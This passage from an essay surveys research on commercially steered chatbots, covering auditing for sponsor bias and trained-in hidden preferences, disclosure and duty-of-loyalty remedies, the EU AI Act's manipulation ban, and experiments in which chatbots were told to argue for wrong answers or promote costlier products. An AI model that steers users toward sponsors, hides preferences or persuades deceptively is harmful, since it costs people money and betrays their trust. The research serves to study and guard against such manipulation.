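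Chatbots can also adapt their wording and recommendations to the user. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, chatbots tailored their descriptions to the participant 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 62 percentage points more often to customers who seemed wealthy than to others. If two customers compared their recommendations, they could easily attribute the difference to their different needs.

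Even without a sponsor, two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), three times each. They measured how far two answers A and B overlapped with

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of products in both answers divided by the number in either. The average for repeated questions was 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and only 0.18 for ChatGPT. These figures are somewhat too low, since the same phone under two slightly different names counted as two products. ChatGPT nevertheless stated a personal preference, in phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini. A user who receives such a firm verdict has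 no hint that the next person may get another one. And if she does find out, the difference is not evidence of steering, because unsteered chatbots vary as well.

The argument from missing information applies fully to a shop or travel site that names its sponsors in its chatbot's system prompt, but not to ChatGPT's labelled advertisements if, as OpenAI states, they run on separate systems from the chat model.

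### What an auditor needs to know

The auditor's 99% depends on knowing that an honest chatbot would recommend brand A 20% of the time. Some real brands are more famous than others, and chatbots favour some without payment. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 questions about business software, consultants, payment services, online shops and health technology to three AI systems, five times each. For 204 questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that when researchers asked three models in English for their top five skincare brands, the established brands under study appeared in every list.

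Suppose brand A is so well known that an honest chatbot would recommend it half the time. The same 12 recommendations in 20 conversations now give a ratio of (0.6/0.5)¹² · (0.4/0.5)⁸, or about 1.5, and the auditor's estimate rises only from 5% to 7%. A high frequency is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows how often the chatbot would recommend the brand without a sponsor. The auditor could find this out by running the same model without the operator's instructions, but that requires the operator's cooperation or a leak.

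Auditors also have to test the product that customers use. Researchers often send their questions through an API, the connection that companies provide for software developers, because that is easier to automate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to ChatGPT's website and its API a fraction of a second apart, and found that the two shared only 12% of the web domains they cited.

A preference that someone has trained into the model is harder still to find, since an auditor may not think to ask about the right subject. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave a small language model a preference for the soft drink Fanta that rarely showed unless the conversation turned to drinks. Petri, an automated auditing program, was told to look for hidden preferences but was not told the topic, and it found this one in 33% of its sessions. The researchers then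 trained a small add-on for the original model to imitate the altered one. The add-on had too little capacity to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly picked up the strongest, which was the preference for Fanta. With the add-on, the preference was exaggerated, and Petri found it every time. But the method requires access to both models, which a shop's customers do not have. A customer looking for a drink would happen to ask about the right subject, but she would see only one answer.

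### Where users can manage alone

The argument is much weaker when the user knows the subject. Suppose she works in an audio shop and knows that an honest adviser would recommend brand A only 2% of the time. If she already suspected that company, a single recommendation would multiply the odds by 0.6/0.02, or 30, and raise her estimate from 5% to 61%. The chatbot might only be incompetent, but she would have good reason to ignore its advice either way. She can also notice omissions, because she knows what a full answer would include.

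Simple checks can protect even users who never notice the steering. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight test on ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and two OpenAI models. They then added a short request to the traveller's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%, and OpenAI's models never did, down from 53%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser reduced the open-weight models' rate only to 20%.

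This is the best evidence against the pessimists, and the remedy requires only one sentence from the user. However, the test suited the remedy, because the assistant had both flights in front of it, their schedules were comparable, and price decided between them. An assistant that chooses which five of 200 headphones to put in the table can steer the user through that selection, and a table helps little with qualities that nobody has measured. Maier and colleagues did not try the request on people in financial trouble, to whom the two OpenAI models suggested a payday lender in all 200 trials. They point out that people in that position can hardly shop around.

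### When second opinions are independent

Asking a second chatbot does little to help a user detect steering. In the five-brand example, an honest second chatbot names each brand 20% of the time, so it agrees with the first one 20% of the time whether or not the first is steered, and the user can't infer steering from whether the two agree. She does gain another brand to consider, and if she asks enough independent systems, she will notice when one of them keeps recommending a brand that the others rarely mention.

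If the same sponsor has paid for both chatbots, they agree more often:

0.6² + 4 · 0.1² = 0.40

Two matching recommendations are then twice as likely as from honest chatbots, so a user who finds the match reassuring may be drawing the wrong conclusion. With real products, though, two honest chatbots will also agree when one brand is plainly better.

Chatbots' opinions can also fail to be independent without any sponsor. Two shops' assistants may run on the same model, so that a bias in it affects both. Even separately built models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with components in common tend to give similar outputs, and that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so a user who consults only the best chatbots may get less variety than she expects. If two chatbots each overlook a product's defect 10% of the time, both will overlook it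 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always err together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly argues that when several banks or employers use a common model, applying to more than one protects people far less than they would expect.

Agreement between chatbots is hard to interpret without a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives the simplest one, which assumes that models err independently. Two models that are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ should then agree on a yes-or-no question with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If each is right 80% of the time, they should agree 68% of the time, so frequent agreement does not by itself show that they share a bias. The paper adds that the conclusion depends on the baseline, models and questions a researcher chooses.

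In Żatuchin's study, the three systems had the same most-named brand on 57% of the questions in February 2026 and 61% in September, more than chance would produce. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered without searching the web, agreed with each other more than either did with Perplexity, which looks up documents for every answer. That supports the advice to consult a source that gets its information a different way, as long as the same company isn't paying for both.

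## Two views on protection: tell users more, or stop depending on their judgement

If users cannot detect steering from a single conversation, one remedy is to tell them more, especially about whom the chatbot works for. Another is for the companies behind chatbots to take responsibility for the advice, so that users no longer have to judge it well to be safe. Most of the evidence on both remedies comes from decades of applying them to doctors, auditors and financial advisers.

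### How knowledge of persuasion protects people

The psychological case for disclosure starts from the model Friestad and Wright set out in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025), Isaac and Calder describe this knowledge as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve.

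When someone recognizes a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes for her. Suppose a waiter tells a diner that the sea bass is excellent tonight. She takes this as a tip from someone who has seen the kitchen, until she learns that the manager wants the bass gone by closing time. Now she takes it as a sales pitch. She may think up reasons to doubt him or wonder why he didn't mention the lamb. Nelson et al., in *Building Persuasion Knowledge with Subvertising*, treat such scrutiny and scepticism as defences that people acquire along with persuasion knowledge. She may also order the bass anyway. In the model, people use a persuasion attempt to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller, but they don't necessarily reject what the seller tells them.

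On this account, a user of a steered chatbot may have all the knowledge she needs and never think to use it. A caveat attached only to the rival's headphones doesn't look like a tactic. A notice that the shop earns a commission on one brand would prompt her to look at the caveat again.

Some assumed numbers show how much such a notice could matter. Suppose one of five brands of headphones suits a customer best, and she has no idea which, so each has a 20% chance. An honest chatbot names the best brand 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. If it names brand A, the odds that A is best go from 1 to 4 up to

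(1/4) · (0.80/0.05) = 4

which is a probability of 80%. Now suppose that brand A is paying, and that the chatbot names it 90% of the time when it is best and 60% of the time when it isn't. The odds become

(1/4) · (0.90/0.60) = 0.375

or about 27%. A customer who doesn't know about the payment will be 80% confident when she should be 27% confident.

However, she could work out the 27% only because the example supplied the 60%. If she saw only a notice that the shop earns a commission, she would not know how much the commission biases the advice. Daylian Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists three conditions that disclosure has to meet. Listeners must be able to estimate how much the conflict has influenced the adviser, they must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure must have no harmful effects of its own that they fail to correct.

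### The right to know

There is also a moral case for disclosure, even if disclosure does not improve anyone's decisions. People are entitled to know whose purpose a conversation serves, because otherwise they cannot really decide whether to take part in it. Cain cites the US senator Philip Hart, who argued in 1975 that disclosing politicians' conflicts of interest was a sufficient response to them, because voters could then decide whether a possible conflict had influenced an official.

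Many people want this information even when they don't plan to act on it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy cite a survey in which most patients wanted to know if their doctor had received a gift worth over $100 from a drug company. Most also said such a gift would undermine their trust.

Disclosure lets people make different choices. One traveller may gladly use a free assistant funded by commissions because she already knows which flight she wants, while another may prefer to pay for impartial advice. A regulator who bans the free assistant makes that decision for both of them. But this argument for disclosure assumes that the second traveller can find an impartial assistant at an acceptable price. If every assistant earns commissions, she can do little with what disclosure tells her.

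*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment with just over 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Before their appointments, the clinic sent some of them a letter disclosing that their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of the patients who were sent the letter knew about the relationship. But patients in this group trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and kept their appointments as often. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

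Someone who cares about autonomy can call the disclosure a success, since the patients knew the facts and chose to stay with their doctor. Sah suspects that they reasoned towards the conclusion they wanted, because looking for another doctor while ill is hard. We can't tell from the experiment which interpretation is right, but it shows that people can read and understand a disclosure without changing what they do.

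### The coin-jar experiment

The case for duties on providers draws heavily on an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. According to Cain's dissertation, 147 students took part, some as advisers and the others as estimators, who guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

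Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one condition, their advisers did too. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value. For half of these advisers, the estimator saw a disclosure of the conflict in large bold type directly below the suggestion.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
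|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested figures $3.32 above their private estimates when estimators weren't told about the conflict, and $7.10 above when they were. Estimators trusted the advice less after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, while the average distance between suggestion and guess grew by only $2.47.

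Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel morally licensed to mislead someone who has had fair warning. They may also exaggerate strategically, to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice.

The evidence about advisers is stronger than the evidence about estimators. The extra discounting was not statistically significant, and the loss in estimators' earnings fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.052). The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right because students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. Their individual guesses were still further off than without disclosure.

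Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh and kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to bring them closer to the true price, but disclosure had also increased the advisers' exaggeration by about $19,000.

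Even a warning that names the direction of a bias may not be enough. In another study that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from a person trying to get an artificially high answer out of them. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and no version of the warning made a significant difference.

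Some of these mechanisms may not apply to chatbots. Moral licence depends on disclosure easing the adviser's conscience, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything that works the same way. Strategic exaggeration applies more easily, because the operator can do it. A shop that finds its customers discounting the assistant's advice can rewrite the system prompt to make the recommendations stronger.

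### Distrusted advice that people still follow

Disclosure can also make biased advice harder to refuse. In the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 240 members of the public took part in pairs in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair read the other's advice and then chose between two die-roll lotteries, A and B. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred the prizes in A. In two of the three conditions, the adviser won a prize only if the chooser took B.

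When these advisers recommended B without disclosing their interest, 53% of choosers followed the advice. When advisers had to write out a sentence disclosing it, 81% did. Yet choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, were less pleased with their choice, and felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down. Sah and colleagues call this a panhandler effect. The adviser means the disclosure as a warning, but the chooser hears a request for a favour from someone standing in front of her. Disclosure still raised compliance, from 36% to 82%, in a second experiment where the difference in value between the lotteries was about twice as large.

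Sah describes a similar result from a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man offered passengers who completed a survey either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he gave no advice, 8% took the ticket, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, though they trusted him less.

The pressure seems to come from the adviser's presence. Compliance was 84% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but 52% when choosers learned about it from a third party. It also fell from 88% to 50% when choosers could revise their decision after the adviser had left. This is fairly good news for chatbot users, who usually decide alone and can close the window without offending anyone. A chatbot that talks like a friend might recreate some of this pressure, but finding out would require experiments with chatbots.

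Disclosure may also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah reports a randomized experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play a surgeon explaining two treatments for prostate cancer. Of those who heard him admit to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of the others. Readers of a blog post were likewise more persuaded when a bold notice stated that a company had paid for it, and fewer than half of them remembered the notice. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as it had been without a disclosure. These results weaken the case for basing policy on the persuasion knowledge model, because people may not stop to consider what a label implies even when it is large and clear.

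### What providers would have to do instead

Sah concludes that responsibility should shift from the people who receive advice to those who provide it. For chatbots, this could begin with how the models behave. Claude 4.5 Opus, unlike the other models in Wu and colleagues' tests, almost never suggested a payday lender to people in financial trouble. Developers can evidently build a model that declines an instruction to suggest one, and users then don't need to notice the instruction.

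A duty of loyalty would make this an obligation. Lawyers and doctors must put the interests of their clients and patients ahead of their own. This duty applies whether or not the client could have spotted a betrayal, so it suits people who cannot judge the advice they get. A travel assistant under such a duty would have to recommend the flight that best suits the traveller, even if another paid a higher commission. The duty would bind the company, because a chatbot cannot lose a licence or pay damages.

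Professional norms themselves seem to have some influence on advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias in advice when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Travel sites and online shops have no settled norm of putting customers first, so a law would have to create one.

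Companies could also be required to submit their chatbots to outside audits. An auditor can compare many conversations, which makes steering far easier to find, but may have conflicts of interest too. Cain recalls that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose this. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. A chatbot auditor who hopes to sell other services to the developer would have the same reason to be lenient.

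### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and banned some manipulation outright. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

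1. It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

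The EU AI Act's ban covers subliminal techniques, which are hidden by definition, but its wording does not require manipulative techniques to be hidden, so an open guilt trip could qualify. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as targeting AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing. In *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss also describes the ban as aimed at covert influence.

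The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. On that reading, it could cover learned sycophancy, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation excludes. But a company's lawyers could argue that the word "purposefully" in the ban requires intent.

The requirement of significant harm would exclude most commercial steering. A traveller who pays twice the necessary fare has probably not lost enough to qualify. A person in debt who takes out a payday loan on a chatbot's suggestion has a better claim, and might also rely on Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that fall outside the ban, including companion chatbots designed to be more engaging without manipulative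 or deceptive practices. Using AI to personalize advertising is not inherently manipulative either, provided that the advertising obeys other laws.

The European Commission does address chatbots in its non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to take proportionate measures against harmful manipulation before releasing it, such as safe design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use. Businesses that deploy the chatbot must not bypass those safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Consumer protection law still applies to whatever the bans leave out, which probably includes the more expensive flight.

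### How disclosure changes advisers

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the coin-jar advisers had no way to avoid their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers choose whether to have one. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. The advisee saw only nine dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number. When advisers automatically earned more for high estimates, disclosure backfired as before. Their advice averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it.

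In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn either $5 if the advisee was accurate or $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they knew that the advisee would learn of their choice, 33% did. The proportion of accurate advisees rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 advisers, mandatory disclosure cut acceptance of the conflict from 39% to 16%, and the proportion of accurate advisees rose from 30% to 51%. Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons.

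Disclosure protected these advisees mainly by changing the advice before they received it, so it did not depend on their ability to discount biased advice. This is the best argument for disclosing chatbots' incentives, because many of those incentives are avoidable. A travel site, for example, doesn't have to put a commission in its assistant's system prompt. But a company that built its assistant to earn commissions would have to give up its business, while the advisers in the experiment were individuals who gave up a chance of $10.

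Companies sometimes improve when information about them is made public. Sah and Loewenstein note that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner once they had to display hygiene grades, and that carmakers improved their designs after rollover ratings were published. The record in medicine is less encouraging. Deck and Tracy cite research showing that when American states made drug companies' payments to doctors public, payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those who had been accepting more.

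Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure in the dot experiment, but advisees there received a message whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice when information is missing. Sah and Loewenstein give the example of films that studios withhold from critics, which earn more than films with bad reviews because some cinemagoers don't guess why they were withheld. Similarly, a traveller may not notice that an assistant hasn't mentioned commissions.

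### Who would detect a breach

Duties also have a weakness, because somebody has to catch the companies that break them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, raise this problem with experiments that favour disclosure, but it applies to duties too. In one of those experiments, by Church and Kuang, disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish advisers for bad advice. But the experimenters knew which advice was false, so advisers who had given bad advice were penalised automatically once an investor asked for sanctions. In real life, a bad investment may result from bias or bad luck. Cain and Banker add that most doctors with conflicts of interest sincerely believe in what they prescribe, which makes their bias even harder to prove.

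Competition between advisers also relies on users detecting bad advice. Deck and Tracy had advisers compete for clients, who rated them with up to five stars. When the advisers' bonus for one jar was not disclosed, their wish for good ratings was enough to prevent any systematic bias towards that jar. The bias returned when the bonus was disclosed, which suggests that a warning lowers the standard people expect of an adviser. Clients in this experiment learned the value of the jar they had chosen and were given a rough idea of the other's, whereas a traveller seldom learns the price of a flight her assistant didn't mention.

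Chatbots are in one respect easier to police than doctors, because a system prompt that tells an assistant to favour an airline is written evidence of what the operator wanted. Authorities don't have to work out what the assistant sincerely believed, but they do have to obtain the prompt. According to the European Commission, national authorities can act under the AI Act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Victims are unlikely to complain about manipulation they haven't noticed, so authorities would have to look for it themselves. If the preference emerged in training, there may be no instruction to find.

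### Where the two views are compatible

Much of what each side wants would help the other. Auditors and regulators need to see system prompts and commission agreements before they can enforce a duty, and requiring companies to hand these over is a form of disclosure. This kind of disclosure avoids the problems in the experiments on listeners, because auditors and regulators know what to look for and feel no pressure to oblige anyone. Publishing some of the same facts might also shame companies into refusing the worst conflicts of interest. The professions already mix the two approaches. As Sah and colleagues note, the American Medical Association's code of ethics requires doctors to disclose when they refer patients to a facility they partly own. The AI Act also mixes them, adding transparency duties in Article 50 to the bans in Article 5.

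The two views conflict over whether a warning excuses the company. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that it earns a commission, recommends the more expensive flight, and she books it. On Hart's view, she knew about the conflict of interest and made her choice. If the company owes her a duty of loyalty, it has still failed her. Sah observes that disclosure appeals to advisers partly because it may relieve them of responsibility and liability if things go badly. Cain and Banker worry that relying on disclosure will displace efforts to eliminate conflicts of interest.

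The law could treat open selling differently from advice. A chatbot plainly labelled as a sponsor's sales agent could promote the sponsor's products as a shop assistant does, subject to the usual rules against deception. A company that offers an assistant as the customer's adviser would owe the customer loyalty, even if it disclosed its commissions. This would restrict some informed adults, such as the traveller who is happy with a free but biased adviser, though she could still use a free sales agent.

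## Whether users learn to tell reliable advice from unreliable advice

If users got better at judging chatbots with practice, they would need less protection through disclosure or the law. But even someone who has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions can learn how reliable it is only if she finds out whether its answers were right. Researchers can measure how much this feedback matters by using questions with known answers and setting in advance how often the chatbot argues for the right one.

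### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The undergraduates in the first two experiments got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so they had plenty to gain from good advice.

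They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The instructions called it an advisor and warned that it might not always be correct. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched. Some participants got feedback by seeing the correct answer after each conversation.

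| Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Switched if adviser had always been right | If right half the time | If never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of it; feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of it; no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of it, and correct; feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure of it, and correct; no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Sure of it; feedback; newer chatbot | 90% | 55% | not tested |
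| Sure of it; feedback; human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third and fourth rows describe an experiment with 420 students, which gives the clearest evidence on feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. Students who received feedback followed the chatbot's advice 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. After four conversations with a chatbot that was wrong every time, the students without feedback were no more careful in the next one.

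The 67% is less encouraging than it looks, because the fifth question was the one each participant was most confidently right about (average confidence was 95%), and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. So two thirds of the people who had learned that their adviser was excellent then let it talk them out of something they knew. Feedback had given them a sensible opinion of the chatbot in general (calibration), but it didn't help them see that this answer was the exception (discrimination). The owner of a shopping assistant that errs only where it earns a commission would benefit if users learned this way.

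Some people also still trusted the chatbot after feedback showed it was unreliable. Those who were unsure of their own answer followed its advice 61% of the time after seeing it get four out of four questions wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated that unsure people would change their minds about 40% of the time anyway, and 61% was significantly higher.

### Trust that starts high

Participants in these experiments mostly relied on the chatbot from the start, rather than waiting for it to prove reliable. In the experiment with the newer chatbot, 83% of participants it contradicted in the first conversation took its side. In the first experiment, where participants got feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those it contradicted in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

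Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in chatbots with experience rather than gain it. That is broadly right, though a good record seems to increase trust somewhat. Their planned comparison found no significant rise in persuasion between the first conversation and the last, but the chatbot had argued for the truth more often in the first, which made it easier to believe. In a fairer comparison that they made afterwards, the persuasion rate of a consistently helpful chatbot rose from 74% to 90%.

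Users' initial trust in a chatbot matters when they never get feedback on its advice. Those who start out distrusting it will miss some good advice, while those who start out trusting it will keep following bad advice indefinitely.

When the chatbot argued against their own view in the first four conversations of the experiment with 420 students, even participants without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. They noticed something wrong with many of the false arguments, yet they were no less likely to follow the chatbot in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People are often advised to try a chatbot on subjects they know before relying on it elsewhere. This is a good test, but they apparently need to keep track of the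 chatbot's mistakes deliberately, since they don't lower their trust of their own accord.

People also had to be quite confident in their answers to catch false arguments. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% sure of their answer gave in to true and false arguments about equally often, while people who were 90% sure gave in to true arguments about 17 percentage points more often than to false ones. But participants felt that sure about only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability resisted no better than others, while people who enjoy thinking hard resisted slightly better.

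Even participants who learned that the chatbot was unreliable could not tell why. After feedback on a chatbot that was always wrong, they rated the likelihood that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to mislead them, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. A user in this position knows to stop following the advice but has no particular reason to suspect the company behind it.

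### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the last of the four experiments, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and had some of them act as advisers. The rest got advice from either one of these people or OpenAI's GPT-5, and all of them also got feedback. They weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Across all five conversations, participants ended up on the adviser's side 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person.

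A good record made participants much more likely to follow the chatbot, but only slightly more likely to follow human advisers. They switched to the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. People were also much worse than the chatbot at defending falsehoods. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while the chatbot succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Research on human advisers finds that people learn whom to follow, but it may overstate how well they learn this with chatbots, because part of what protects listeners from human advisers is that most people argue badly for false claims.

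These advisers were ordinary participants, though, and the researchers had assigned them a side whether or not they understood the question. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Anyone who heard that and then learned that the adviser's answer was correct could reasonably think the adviser had been lucky. A physics teacher with a perfect record might have earned as much trust as GPT-5 did.

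### How far the results apply

Most of the participants were psychology students at one American university, and they earned nothing extra for being right. The older group recruited online always received feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without it comes only from the students. The questions were puzzles with two possible answers, which people may care about less than their health or savings, and everything took place in one sitting. The chatbots also argued for wrong answers on purpose. A chatbot that is wrong by accident might argue less skilfully or concede when challenged.

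In one respect the experiments made learning too easy. An adviser that is always right is very different from one that is never right, and four questions are plenty to tell them apart. Real chatbots differ much less. Suppose a user wonders whether hers is right 90% of the time or only 80%, and starts at even odds. Each answer that she checks and finds correct multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each error multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or one half. After four correct answers she can be only 62% confident that she has the better chatbot. If it really is right nine times in ten, she will need to check about 80 answers:

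1.125⁷² · 0.5⁸ ≈ 19

Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of 95%. Few people check 80 answers on one subject.

### Choosing between two funds

Students might think harder if a wrong answer cost them money. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a financial decision with a right answer and paid them according to the result. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and chose an amount to put into an index fund every time. They also chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

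Because both funds follow the same index, the ups and downs of the market affect them equally, and only the fees matter. The final value is proportional to

(x − 2) · 0.91 with provider A

(x − 6) · 0.97 with provider B

so A is better whenever x is below 66.7, and B is better above it. An investor who puts in 100 each time keeps the equivalent of 89.18 per period with A and 91.18 with B. Whatever the index does, one provider leaves her with less money, so nobody can defend the worse choice as a matter of taste or of appetite for risk.

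Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. Others first consulted a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen provider. When it promoted the better one, 87% of investors chose correctly, 23.6 percentage points more than without advice. When it promoted the worse one, 34% did, 29.3 points fewer than without advice. The simple average of these two groups is 61%, so investors would have done at least as well to ignore the chatbot. When the researchers asked the same model which provider was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time.

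Bad advice swayed even investors who tended to choose well without it. Among those for whom provider B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did after the chatbot recommended A. These investors had put more money into the fund and scored higher on average for financial literacy. Some may have just looked for the lower percentage fee, which happened to give the right answer in their case. People who follow a rule of thumb without knowing the reason for it are easy to argue out of it.

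In another version, investors learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, who played the bank, would get a bonus depending on which provider the investor chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to make people sceptical, but it made no detectable difference. 90% chose correctly when the bank's chatbot promoted the better provider and 35% when it promoted the worse one. However, investors weren't told which choice earned the bonus or how large it was. They knew the bank had an interest in their choice but not whether it conflicted with their own, and for about half of them it didn't. The result is therefore evidence against vague disclosures, but it doesn't show what a notice naming the favoured provider would do.

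Human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting, had less influence than the chatbot whichever provider they promoted. 80% of investors chose correctly when the adviser promoted the better provider, and 49% when the adviser promoted the worse one. A smaller group of advisers who said they worked in finance had influence closer to the chatbot's, at 82% and 38%.

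Each investor made this decision once, so the experiment measures how far people trust a chatbot at the outset, not what they learn later. But it shows why investors would struggle to learn from a bad choice. For someone who invests 100 each time, the choice of provider changes the final sum by about 2%, while the index rises 30% or falls 10% in every period. Investors see only their own fund's results, so bad advice would look good when the market did well.

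### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

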